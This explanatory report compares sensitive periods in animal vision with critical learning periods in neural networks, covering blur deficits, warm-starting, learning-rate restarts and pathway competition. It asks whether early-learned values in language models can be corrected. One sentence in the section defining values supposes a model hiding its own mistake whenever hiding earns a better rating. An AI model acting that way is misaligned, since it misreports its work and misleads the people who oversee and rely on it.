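# Critical learning periods in neural networks and sensitive periods in human development: can values learned early be corrected later?

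## What is a sensitive period, and how is one shown to exist?

A sensitive period is a limited stage of development during which experience has an unusually strong effect on learning. A critical period is a sensitive period whose effects later experience cannot fully undo. The idea comes from biology and medicine. Ducklings form a lasting bond within days of hatching with whichever animal most resembles a parent. *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited* (Mitchell and Maurer, 2022) describes an eye surgeon's 1929 book on 1,729 children with squints, which reported that patching the better eye seldom helped after the age of seven. In the 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel tested the idea by closing one eye in young kittens.

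Computer scientists have since borrowed the term for artificial neural networks, some of which perform worse after early training on flawed data, even if they then train on good data for a long time. Language models may acquire tendencies early in training that their developers later want to change. How well developers can change them depends on what kind of lasting effect early training has.

### Two definitions

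*Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* (Knudsen, 2004) gives the usual definitions. A sensitive period is a limited stage during which experience affects the brain unusually strongly. It is also a critical period if the resulting change is irreversible. Young barn owls have a sensitive period, but not a critical one, for learning a map that matches sounds to places. An experimenter who distorts their hearing or vision can give them a badly wrong map, but restoring normal hearing and vision can still correct it in adulthood. Ducklings bond with their parent during a critical period, and once it has closed, experience does not change their preference.

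Adult owls relearned in richer surroundings but not in individual cages. Calling an effect "irreversible" therefore means only that no correction tried so far has reversed it, and a period thought to be critical can turn out to be merely sensitive when researchers find a better correction.

Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin (2020), in *Sensitive periods in human development*, object to defining these periods as the ages when experience has the most effect, because other kinds of learning also vary with age. They reserve the term for stages when the brain is prepared to encode experiences it can expect, such as patterned light or a responsive caregiver. It is doubtful whether an artificial network could have a sensitive period under that definition. Knudsen's broader usage is better for comparing brains with networks, though it leaves open whether their sensitive periods have similar causes.

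### The kitten experiments

Hubel and Wiesel stitched the lids of one eye together, which let in some light but no shapes. Wiesel (1981) reported in *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* that kittens raised this way for their first three months were blind in the closed eye after it was opened. The main change was in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Most cells there normally respond to both eyes, but in these kittens the majority responded only to the eye that had stayed open. Long closure in adult cats produced no such change.

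Age matters, then, but whether the early damage lasts is a separate question. In *Extent of Recovery from the Effects of Visual Deprivation in Kittens* (1965), Wiesel and Hubel reported what happened in seven kittens when they reopened a closed eye and waited. They had closed one eye in six of the kittens for three months. They then left both eyes open in two of these and closed the good eye in the other four to force them to use the deprived one. The seventh kitten had both eyes closed and then one reopened. The recovery periods lasted 3 to 18 months.

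The kittens recovered very little. The first began to notice large moving objects after two or three weeks, and after three months could sometimes follow one for a few seconds, but it still walked into things. Forcing the use of the deprived eye barely helped. In one kitten that had relied on the deprived eye alone for three months, 45 of the 54 recorded cortical cells still responded only to the other eye.

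Wiesel and Hubel could not choose between two explanations. Lost connections might be unable to re-form properly, or an animal might be too old at three months for any of its connections to change much. They pointed out that the damage takes a month or two to produce, and by then the flexible stage may be nearly over.

Reopening the eye sooner gave different results. Mitchell and Maurer describe a 1974 experiment in which nine weeks of reversed closure (bad eye open, good eye shut) began at either 5 or 14 weeks of age. The cortex shifted completely to the eye that had been closed first when reversal began at 5 weeks, but did not shift at all when it began at 14 weeks. Movshon (1976), in *Reversal of the Behavioural Effects of Monocular Deprivation in the Kitten*, reversed the closure in eighteen kittens at 5, 6 or 7 weeks and gave them simple tests such as following a moving hand. All were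 practically blind in the reopened eye at first. Movshon reports that the eye performed normally after 6 days in the youngest group, 24 days in the middle group and 9 weeks in the oldest. The trend is less clear than those figures suggest, since one kitten in the oldest group did almost perfectly after 6 days.

### The deficit-timing test

This work provides a general test. The experimenter introduces a deficit, meaning a temporary flaw in the input, and varies when it starts and how long it lasts. Every group then gets the same good experience, and the experimenter measures the outcome. If a deficit of the same length does much more harm at one stage than at others, that stage is a sensitive period. If the harm also remains after every reasonable attempt to correct it, the stage is a critical period.

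The times are tied together by simple arithmetic. Write *s* for the start of the deficit, *d* for its length and *r* for the good experience that follows:

end of deficit = *s* + *d*

age at measurement = *s* + *d* + *r*

An experimenter cannot vary one of these while holding all the others constant. Suppose three groups of kittens each have an eye closed for four weeks, starting at week 4, week 8 or week 16, and the experimenter examines them all at one year. The first group has had 44 weeks to recover and the third only 32, so early closure will look less harmful than it is. Holding recovery time (*r*) constant removes that error, but the groups are then measured at different ages, so each also needs undamaged animals of the same age for comparison.

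The kitten literature contains a real example of this error. Hubel and Wiesel (1970), in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, estimated that susceptibility begins at about the fourth week of life and ends at about the third month. Mitchell and Maurer traced that end date to a single cat, which had one eye closed for three months from the age of 4 months. The cat was examined 16 months later, after a long stretch with both eyes open in which some damage could have healed. A later team closed one eye for three months in cats of various older ages, and still found effects at 8 to 9 months but not at about 12. These samples were also small (six cats at the younger age, four at the older), but the results suggest that the period lasts nearly a year rather than three months.

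Reversal experiments confound age with length of deprivation. A kitten whose closed eye reopens at 7 weeks is older than one whose eye reopens at 5 weeks, and it has also been deprived for two weeks longer. Either difference could explain the slower recoveries Movshon found. Wiesel and Hubel had met the same ambiguity.

Wiesel's monkeys help to distinguish the two explanations. Closing one eye for the first time at age one still shifted the cortex moderately towards the open eye, so the cortex had kept some plasticity, its ability to change in response to new experience. But in a monkey whose eye had been shut for its whole first year, reversing the closure at that age had no effect. Wiesel took this to mean that connections are harder to repair once they have changed. This is weak evidence, with only one animal in each condition, but Mitchell and Maurer find the same pattern in other monkeys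 and treat the periods for damage and recovery as separate. This kind of resistance to change is called entrenchment when it affects specific early-learned content that later learning has built on. It differs from a loss of plasticity, which would make all new learning harder.

The choice of measure can also mislead. Hubel and Wiesel scored each cell by how strongly it favoured one eye over the other. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, argue that this score has no clear connection with how well an animal sees, and that it created a false impression of a safe interval just after the eyes open. In mice, closing one eye during that interval impairs cortical responses to the open eye but hardly shifts the balance between the eyes, so the score does not detect the harm. In their view, the critical period has no real opening and is defined only by its closure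 and the permanence that follows.

### Missing experience and wrong experience

Lacking an experience has different consequences from having the wrong one. A songbird raised without hearing any song can still memorise its species' song at an age when a bird that has already memorised an abnormal song no longer can. Kittens raised in complete darkness also stay changeable for longer than kittens raised in the light with their eyelids stitched shut. Knudsen's explanation is that a circuit that experience has never strongly activated has not yet stabilised any pattern. The sensitive period still ends eventually, and a bird that hears no song throughout it sings abnormally for life.

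Closing one eye deprives that eye of experience, but it also gives the cortex unequal input from the two eyes, and the cortex organises itself around that input. When Wiesel and Hubel closed both eyes for three months, 73% of cortical cells still responded to visual stimulation, whereas very few respond to the deprived eye after only one is closed. Disuse alone cannot explain the difference, and they concluded that the two eyes compete for cells. The kitten with both eyes closed still recovered poorly, so the spared cells did it little good. An artificial squint comes closer to purely wrong experience, because both eyes see clearly but point in different directions. Three of four monkeys with an early squint kept normal sharpness in each eye but could not fuse the two images.

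Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin distinguish deprivation experiments, which withhold an experience, from substitution experiments, which replace one example of the experience with another. Deprivation can delay the sensitive period it is supposed to measure, while substitution does not change the timing. Substitution also resembles the learning of values more closely, because a person or a language model with bad early examples has learned something from them.

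### Four meanings of a lasting effect

In its first sense, the phrase refers to an ability that the learner never reaches. The kittens that still collided with chair legs after a year and a half are a clear example. Measuring the deficit requires a performance test and an undamaged animal for comparison.

Slower relearning is a milder outcome. Movshon tested separate kittens at intervals from 3 to 63 days after the reversal. Soon after it, the reopened eye had recovered only slightly. Normal performance appeared in kittens tested later, and recovery generally took longer in kittens that were older at reopening. An experimenter who tested at only one interval might have reported a permanent loss if it was short, or no effect if it was long.

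A trace is a measurable remnant of earlier learning that persists after the behaviour has gone. Barn owls that learned an unusual sound map when young and then returned to a normal one could use the unusual map again as adults, and many of the nerve connections that supported it were still in place. Knudsen warns that such remnants are generally larger than behaviour suggests, because higher-level circuits compensate for lower-level ones that have not recovered.

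Finally, early experience can change a preference, and the change can survive the same later experience that gives other learners the usual preference. The duckling that bonded with the wrong species is an example. It sees and walks normally but follows a different animal. In an experiment that Mitchell and Maurer describe, kittens saw movement in one direction through one eye, and then the experimenters switched both the eye and the direction. Afterwards most cortical cells favoured the eye that was open last, but they still responded best to the direction seen first. These are preferences of cells and not of animals, so the case is only an analogy for values, but it is a reason not to take recovery on one measure as evidence of recovery on another.

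### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a large formula containing adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine the output it gives for any input. The weights start out random. Training feeds in an example, compares the output with a target and computes a loss, a number that is larger the worse the output. Gradient descent then finds how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

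new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. If the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Image networks commonly train for dozens or hundreds of epochs.

To run the deficit-timing test on a network, experimenters corrupt the training data between two chosen epochs, for instance by blurring the images. This is in some ways far easier than working with kittens, because an experimenter can copy the weights at any moment and train the copies on different data. A fresh network trained only on the later, clean data is a useful extra control. If it also performs poorly, the clean training was too brief, and the early deficit may not have caused the shortfall. The learning rate is a new confound. Engineers usually lower it during training,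 so the same data change the weights less when they arrive late, and a late correction can fail for that reason alone.

Language models learn by the same rule, in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection, most of which it may see only once. Midtraining is the last part of pretraining and usually uses selected, higher-quality text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for good answers. Fine-tuning is the general term for further training a model on a smaller dataset. "Early" can therefore mean either the first part of pretraining or all of it.

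### What counts as a value, and as its correction

In this report, a value is a stable tendency in what a person or model prioritises and chooses, where stable means that it holds across different situations and wordings. A value becomes visible when two things worth having conflict. The definition doesn't require feelings or consciousness, but it does separate values from abilities. For example, a model might be able to describe its own mistake accurately when asked, but hide the mistake whenever hiding it gets a better rating. More practice at accurate description would improve that skill, but might not change what the model prioritises.

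According to Universität Hamburg's *Sensitive Periods for Cognitive Change*, people's basic outlook on themselves and others is assumed to originate in early childhood, but nobody yet knows whether there is a sensitive period for it.

Correction means that later experience makes a learner's choices match those of a comparable learner that never had the bad start. The new choices must extend to situations that the corrective experience did not cover, and they must last after the correction stops. Reversed eye closure shows why they must last. The sharpness that kittens regained in the deprived eye often faded, and vision in the good eye worsened as the deprived eye improved. According to Mitchell and Maurer, the kittens that ended with stable, normal sharpness in both eyes had the good eye covered for only 50 to 70% of each day and used both eyes for the rest.

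## Does a flawed start to training permanently damage a neural network?

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) ran the deficit-timing test on networks that classify photographs. They reported that a network trained first on blurred images stays worse at recognising sharp ones, however long it then trains on them. Others have since reproduced the harm, but it is less clear whether it is permanent, because much of it disappears when the later training uses a higher learning rate.

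### The blurred-image experiments

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel images, which the network had to sort into ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. For the first *t*₀ epochs, Achille and colleagues shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which removed the fine detail and left broad shapes and colours. They then trained every network on the original images for 160 more epochs, however long its blurred phase had lasted. The control network had no blurred phase (*t*₀ = 0).

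Networks recovered when the training images were blurred only briefly at the start. When the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, they ended up much less accurate than the control, with up to three times its error rate.

A longer deficit also ends later, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of timing. The researchers then fixed the deficit at 40 epochs and varied its start. The deficit did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, in the middle of the stage when accuracy normally climbs fastest, and little or none when it began much later. These results are enough to show a sensitive period, but not a critical one, because the researchers tried to correct the damage only by training longer with the same settings.

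Some researchers use "critical period" more loosely, to mean the epochs when training choices matter most. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) identifies these epochs by measuring how far the weights in each layer have turned away from their starting direction. Restricting expensive techniques, such as training on altered copies of the images, to those epochs cut the cost of training by a factor of up to 2.5 with little loss of accuracy. This is further evidence that early epochs have a large influence, but it doesn't show whether their effects can be reversed.

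### Which flaws leave lasting harm?

Turning every image upside down or permuting the labels in the early epochs left final accuracy almost unchanged. With permuted labels, the network might first learn to call cats ships and later have to learn the right names. This condition is the most like being taught wrong answers. Achille and colleagues explain that neither flaw requires the network to reorganise its connections much. To give wrong names consistently, it still has to learn what distinguishes a cat from a ship, and most of that learning remains useful once the names are right.

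They also replaced the images with random noise, which did less harm than blur even though noise contains no information about photographs. They argue that blurred images teach the network something false, that pictures have no fine structure. After a long blurred phase, the first layer still responded only to smooth patterns, even once the network had trained on sharp images. The noise result roughly parallels the kittens raised in complete darkness, which stayed changeable for longer.

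The damage was greater in deeper networks. The effect also appeared in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and in a simpler network that classified handwritten digits, so it does not depend on one design. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds that critical periods depend mainly on depth and the structure of the data, even in a network whose layers only multiply and add. Achille and colleagues found that sensitivity to blur rose and fell with Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a network's output depends on its weights.

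### The learning rate as a rival explanation

In the main experiment, the learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by 3% each epoch:

learning rate after *t* epochs = 0.05 × 0.97ᵗ

The control network therefore began its clean training at a learning rate of 0.05, while a network that had spent 100 epochs on blurred images began at about 0.0024. Both then had 160 clean epochs, but the second network's learning rate was less than a twentieth of the control's at every stage of clean training, which may be why it failed to recover. A falling learning rate could also help explain why late blur does so little harm, since the weights barely change by then.

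Achille and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate of 0.001. They still found a critical period, though it lasted longer, and concluded that the falling rate cannot explain the effect. The experiment shows that a critical period can occur without a falling rate, but it doesn't show that the damage is permanent, because 0.001 is a fiftieth of the original starting rate and these networks never trained on clean images at a high rate. A better test would raise the rate after the blur ends.

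Changing other training settings mostly shifted the timing of the critical period rather than removing it. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight according to its recent gradients, gave similar results to ordinary gradient descent. Weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step, made a larger difference. Without it, the critical period was shorter and sharper. Increasing it made the period longer, until the network no longer trained properly.

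Batch size, the number of images processed before each weight update, may matter too. A forum post, *epoch wise critical periods and singular learning theory*, replicates the blur effect and reports that the loss of accuracy levelled off when blur lasted 80 to 100 epochs at a batch size of 128, and 120 to 160 epochs at a batch size of 64. Smaller batches make each update noisier, which may keep the network changeable for longer. The evidence is thin, because a batch size of 256 did not clearly make the loss level off earlier. Still, the end of the critical period evidently depends on the training setup as well as on how much the network has seen.

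### Starting with too little data

Early data can have a lasting effect even when it is not corrupted. Companies that receive new data every day often want to continue training yesterday's model instead of starting again. Ash and Adams (2019) studied this practice, known as warm-starting, in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained a ResNet-18 on half of their CIFAR-10 training images until it stopped improving, and then on all of them. For comparison, they trained another network on the full set from random weights.

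The warm-started network fitted the training images as well as the fresh network did, but it did worse on new ones. With the Adam optimiser, it classified 74.4% of unseen images correctly, against 78.0% for the fresh network. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, the ResNet trained with Adam showed practically no gap. Logistic regression, a simpler model with no hidden layers, lost no significant accuracy on any of the three datasets.

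In the first stage, the network trained on a smaller set of images that were sharp, correctly labelled and typical of the later data. A few epochs on this set were still enough to do some damage. The usual explanation of the blur experiment, that the network learned something false about images, therefore cannot explain every case. A network can fit a small dataset by relying on details that happen to distinguish those particular images, and it may keep relying on them when more data arrive.

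Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, and found some warm-started networks that did as well as fresh ones. These took about as long to train as a fresh network, and their final weights were very different from their weights after the first stage, so they seemed to have forgotten what they first learned. This was a failure for Ash and Adams, who wanted to save time, but it is closer to a success for someone who wants to undo early learning.

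Their own remedy keeps more of the early learning. Before the new data arrive, it shrinks every weight and adds a little random noise:

new starting weight = λ × old weight + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

In simple networks, shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves every classification unchanged but makes the network less confident, so familiar images again produce sizeable gradients. When Ash and Adams supplied images 1,000 at a time, shrinking the weights to 0.6 of their size (λ = 0.6) matched the accuracy of training from scratch at every stage and took much less time. A network can evidently recover its ability to generalise without losing everything it learned first.

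### Raising the learning rate after the deficit

Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *A study on the plasticity of neural networks*, reproduced the warm-start gap. It persisted in wider and deeper networks, and when the full dataset replaced the small one gradually. Resetting a few layers did not fully close the gap, but raising the learning rate tenfold for the second stage reduced it substantially. They conjecture that early training makes later updates less noisy, so the network explores fewer solutions before it settles.

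Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, applied this idea to both kinds of flawed start. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% each epoch. He reproduced the blur effect, with accuracy about one percentage point lower than in the original paper. He then reproduced the warm-start effect by replacing the blurred phase with training on only 1,000 clean images, about 2% of the training set. When the first stage was long, this did more damage than the blur had.

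Pawlak then reset the learning rate to 0.1 when training on the full, clean dataset began. The warm-start gap disappeared, and the blur gap nearly closed. Higher restart rates produced better recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of deficit made recovery worse, because the ordinary schedule would still have had a much higher rate (about 0.05 after 20 epochs and 0.03 after 40). This pattern is good evidence that the low learning rate was itself preventing much of the recovery.

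It is not evidence of complete recovery from blur, since a small gap remained, and Pawlak tested the restart with one type of network on one set of images. For warm-starting there is independent support. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, argue that the nominal learning rate matters less than its size relative to the weights. For ordinary gradient descent, they define

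effective learning rate = learning rate ÷ (size of the weights)²

The formula is exact for networks whose output stays the same when all their weights are multiplied by a constant. If the weights double in size during the first stage, the same learning rate then has a quarter of the effect.

Lyle and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full dataset for another 70. When they raised the learning rate for the second stage and also kept the weights from growing, all three groups reached the same final accuracy. Raising the rate while letting the weights grow worked less well. They did not test blurred images, so it is unknown whether limiting weight growth would close the rest of the gap Pawlak found with blurred images.

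The best remedy also varies with the network. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), penalising large or much-altered weights made most small warm-started networks more accurate than fresh ones, but did not help VGG-16, a larger image network. Shrinking and perturbing the weights, or resetting the last layer, worked well in VGG-16 but helped the small networks only slightly.

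To tell whether a method repairs damage from a bad start, researchers need to test it on fresh networks too. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) describes a test of dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Dropout raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points in warm-started networks and by 10.1 points in fresh ones, so most of the benefit had nothing to do with the bad start.

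None of this means that a high enough learning rate will always work, or that patience is an alternative to one. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (2026) proves that a warm-started network can remain stuck for an extremely long time. If the first stage has a fixed length and the learning rate is small enough, the network recovers within a bounded time. But if the first stage lasts beyond a certain threshold, a fresh network can succeed while the warm-started one is still failing after a time of

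e^(c/2η)

where η is the learning rate and c is a positive constant. Halving the learning rate squares this time. Such a failure would eventually end, but it could easily outlast any real training run. The proof guarantees it for only slightly more than 1% of random starting weights, so the result establishes that the failure can happen and says little about how common it is.

### How the type and severity of the flaw matter

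Pawlak also tested a wider range of image corruptions, this time without restarting the learning rate. He used a standard set that grades each corruption from 1 to 5, and fixed the grade at 5. These were the losses of accuracy under the falling learning rate:

| Loss of final accuracy | Corruption in the early epochs |
|---|---|
| None measurable | Brightness, colour saturation, spatter |
| Under 2 percentage points | Gaussian blur, defocus blur, motion blur, zoom blur, fog, frost, snow, impulse noise |
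| Over 2 percentage points | Pixelation, elastic distortion, speckle noise, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, glass blur |

Changes to brightness and colour leave edges and textures mostly intact, and they slightly improved the results when the learning rate was constant. The most harmful corruptions disturb fine local structure, although a person would still recognise many of the images.

For pixelation, Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, Pawlak also varied the severity, extending the scale to 9. More severe deficits generally did more harm, but the ranking of the three changed. At grade 5, Gaussian noise did the most damage after 140 epochs of deficit, but at grade 9 it did the least. This fits Achille and colleagues' finding about pure noise. Moderate noise leaves enough of the image for the network to learn unhelpful patterns, while extreme noise leaves little to learn from. In warm-starting,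 smaller initial datasets did more harm.

Severity helps to explain why other researchers can withhold fine detail for most of training with little loss of accuracy. *EfficientTrain++* (2024) reports that one network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, lost no final accuracy when its images lacked fine detail for 50 to 75% of training. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained networks on shrunken images for the first 150 of 200 epochs and on images 224 pixels wide for the last 50. With early images 112 pixels wide, accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet was 78.4%, compared with 78.6% for a network trained on full-size images for 250 epochs. With early images 64 pixels wide, accuracy fell to 70.6%. The comparison is not a pure test of early deficits, because Zhang and colleagues reset the optimiser when they switched to larger images,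 and a longer final stage might have helped the network that started with 64-pixel images. Still, the results show that a mild deficit can last for three-quarters of training and do almost no harm.

Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, argue that early blur can be beneficial. To imitate the way newborns' poor vision gradually sharpens, they started networks on heavily blurred images and reduced the blur in steps over the first 40 of 200 epochs. Whether this harmed or helped the network depended on the test images. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised the error rate on clean images from 5.24% to 6.92%, but lowered the error rate from 25.03% to 18.78% on images with 15 kinds of corruption that the network had not trained on.

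Most of Raj and Gandhi's gain seems to come from mixing in blurred images at any time, so their result is weaker evidence about early deficits than it first appears. They kept about a fifth of the images blurred in the later epochs to stop the network from forgetting them, so the blur never fully ended. When they simply blurred 20% of the images throughout training, the error rate on corrupted images was 18.02%, nearly as low as the 17.58% for their full method in the same comparison.

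Raj and Gandhi also ran a version closer to the original experiment, with 20 epochs on heavily blurred images followed by 180 on clean ones. The network's error rate on clean images was 20.21%, nearly four times that of ordinary training and far higher than the original experiments would suggest for such a short deficit. They attribute this to the network forgetting what it had learned from blurred images, but forgetting would more easily explain mistakes on blurred images than on sharp ones. The result needs to be replicated before much can be concluded from it.

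### Flaws confined to some classes

In all the experiments described so far, the flaw affected the whole dataset, and researchers could detect the harm in the overall accuracy. Pawlak also trained networks on data in which the early images of only one, two or five of the ten classes were corrupted, then compared their mistakes with those of networks trained only on clean images.

The errors mainly involved the classes whose images had been corrupted. When one class had been corrupted, the finished network often assigned images from other classes to it. When five had been corrupted, the network mistook corrupted classes for clean ones and vice versa, but it did not start confusing the always-clean classes with one another. Overall accuracy could remain high, which might hide the problem. One possible cause is that the network had learned to use the corruption to identify the class. If only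 the cat images are blurred, for example, a network can learn to label smooth images as cats.

A narrow fault of this kind is a closer analogy for a badly learned value than a general loss of sharpness is, since a model may behave well in most situations and badly in a few. It would therefore be useful to know whether a higher learning rate corrects it. Pawlak concludes that these deficits are "less responsive to cyclic learning rate adjustments", meaning schedules that periodically raise the rate again. But he reports no learning-rate restart for the networks with class-specific deficits, so the claim is untested. He argues only that the larger weight changes might be undesirable when most of the classes are already fine, which is a reasonable concern. Testing the claim would require the same two-stage training with the rate returned to 0.1, a fresh network for comparison, and a count of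 the errors in each class.

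## Why can early features be hard to replace in a network whose structure never changes?

Biologists usually attribute critical periods to chemical changes that make an ageing brain less adaptable. An artificial network doesn't age. Its structure stays the same throughout training, and gradient descent can alter any weight at any time. Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why blurred images early in training can still have lasting effects. One is that the network settles into a pattern of strong connections that later training fails to redistribute. The other is that features compete, and whichever the network learns first removes the error that would have driven it to learn the others.

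### Fisher information

Achille and colleagues used Fisher information to find out which connections a network relies on. Fisher information measures how much the network's predictions change when its weights change slightly. If changing a weight barely affects the predictions, that weight has low Fisher information and the network could do without it.

The complete measure is a table with one row and one column for every weight, which is far too large to compute for most networks. Achille and colleagues therefore used its trace, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. If p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x, then

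trace = average of ‖gradient of log p(y|x)‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of the gradient's entries. The average covers all the training images, with labels drawn at random from the network's own predictions. Because the correct labels play no part, the trace measures how sensitive the network is and not how wrong it is.

Fisher information can fall simply because a network has become confident. Suppose a classifier has a single weight, equal to the log-odds that a picture shows a cat. If the resulting probability is p, the trace of the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided (p = 0.5) and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure.

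In networks trained only on sharp images, the trace rose steeply in the early epochs, then fell once accuracy began to level off, even though accuracy kept improving slightly. Achille and colleagues interpret this as the network first memorising, then discarding redundant connections. Sensitivity to blur followed almost the same curve. In networks that started on blurred images, the trace rose higher and stayed high after the blur ended, perhaps because they had to memorise many images individually.

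They also measured each layer separately. A network that trained normally relied mostly on its middle layers (layers 3 to 5 of 7), which process features of intermediate size. After 100 epochs of blur, it relied on layers 6 and 7 instead, since blurred images contain little for the middle layers to detect. If the blur ended early enough, layer 6 quickly lost information and the middle layers gained some. If the blur ended late, the distribution of information across layers hardly changed during the clean training that followed. Upside-down images, which do no lasting harm, did not change the distribution.

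Achille and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation based on Fisher information, which approximates the curvature of the loss (how sharply it bends as the weights change). On their account, a network passes through narrow, highly curved regions while it learns its main features, then enters a wide valley. If the data change after that, the network is trapped in a valley that suits the old data.

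### Does Fisher information cause the sensitivity?

The link between Fisher information and sensitivity to blur is a correlation. Accuracy also rises fastest during the same epochs, and in the main experiment the learning rate fell throughout. Any of these could produce a similar sensitivity curve.

In *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020), Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues changed the Fisher information directly. When they trained image networks with learning rates 10 to 30 times below the best value, the trace of the Fisher information rose sharply early in training, and accuracy on new images was up to 9 percentage points lower than at the best rate. They then added a penalty to the loss that kept the trace small. A small network on CIFAR-10 scored 71.3% at the low rate, 76.9% at the best rate, and 79.7% at the low rate with the penalty. The penalty had to begin early to close the gap.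 This is good evidence that something related to early Fisher information affects the final result, but none of these networks had a temporary deficit.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) found in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* that weight decay improves accuracy mainly when it is applied early in training. Leaving it out for the first 50 epochs raised the error rate from about 5% to 7%. But weight decay also raises the early peak in Fisher information, so a high peak is not always harmful. They warn that the correlation between accuracy and Fisher information at the end of training may be a side effect.

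Their results also show that a "trapped" network's weights can still change. When they switched weight decay on or off late in training, the weights changed considerably but the accuracy did not, so the network was moving only among solutions that performed about equally well. Fisher information is therefore more useful for describing where a network has stored what it learned than for explaining why it doesn't relearn.

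### Competition between two inputs

In the competition account, early features are hard to replace because a network learns only from its errors. If two pathways can supply the same useful feature and one learns it first, the error shrinks, and the other pathway has little left to learn from.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) tested this in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, using an image network with two input pathways. One pathway received the left half of each CIFAR-10 image, the other received the right half, and later layers combined them. The researchers blurred the right half at the start of training, then trained on sharp images for another 180 epochs.

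They also measured how much each unit near the output depended on either input. For each unit, they held one input fixed while varying the other, recorded how much the unit's response varied, and calculated

(variation due to A − variation due to B) ÷ (variation due to A + variation due to B)

A score of 1 means the unit responds only to input A, −1 means only to input B, and 0 means equally to both. In normally trained networks, the scores clustered around 0. After one input had been blurred for long enough, practically all the units responded only to the input that had always been sharp, much like the cortical cells of a kitten with one eye closed. Accuracy fell less, because half an image is often enough to identify an object, so testing accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

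In another experiment, both halves of the input stayed sharp, but during the deficit they came from different images, and the correct label came at random from one of them. This deficit was analogous to a squint, and after it most units responded to only one side instead of combining the two.

The harm was greater when the task required both inputs. Kleinman and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to recognise 400 kinds of action from two frames of a video. The motion between frames often distinguishes one action from another. Early training on frames from unrelated videos reduced final accuracy by up to 20%, and the harm depended on when the mismatch occurred.

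They reasoned that competition should matter less if the network had to use each input to predict the other. They hid patches of both frames and trained the network to reconstruct them, which it could often do from the other frame. After the same kind of deficit, followed by 20 epochs of fine-tuning on action recognition, this network showed almost no sensitive period. The result supports the competition account but doesn't establish it. The reconstruction network may have done better partly because the hidden patches were always correct targets, whereas the labels in the first version became unreliable when the frames were mismatched, since each label described only one of them.

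### The mathematics of a head start

The same three researchers analysed competition mathematically in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*. Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies and adds, so several layers can compute only what a single layer could, but they learn differently. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that these networks go through long plateaus and sudden improvements, as ordinary networks do, and that the equations describing their learning can be solved exactly.

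Consider one feature and two pathways, each with D layers. Within a pathway, the feature passes through a chain of D weights, and the pathway's strength *a* is their product. If all the weights in the chain equal *q*, then *a* = *q*ᴰ. Let *s* be the total strength that the task requires. The error is what the two pathways together have not yet supplied, *s* − *a*₁ − *a*₂. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to this error multiplied by the other D − 1 weights in its chain:

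growth of *q* = *q*^(D−1) · (*s* − *a*₁ − *a*₂)

Since the strength is the product of D such weights, it grows as

growth of *a* = D · *a*^(2−2/D) · (*s* − *a*₁ − *a*₂)

The paper uses separate equations for the final layer and the earlier ones. These equations reduce to this form if all the weights in a chain start equal. The derivation also assumes uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, a squared-error loss, no interference between features, and a learning rate small enough that training is nearly continuous.

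Suppose *s* = 1, and a deficit has kept the second pathway from learning. When it ends, the first pathway has a strength of 0.5 and the second 0.01, so the remaining error is 0.49. From then on both can learn freely:

| Layers per pathway | Growth rates when the deficit ends | Final strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.745 and 0.255 |
| 2 | 0.49 and 0.0098 | 0.98 and 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.58 and 0.0032 | 0.988 and 0.012 |

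With one layer, the exponent is zero and both pathways grow at the same rate. They split the remaining 0.49 equally, which reduces the ratio of the first pathway's strength to the second's from 50 to about 3. With two layers, each pathway grows in proportion to its current strength, so the first stays 50 times as strong as the second, and their final strengths are 50/51 and 1/51. With three layers, the ratio increases from 50 to about 83.

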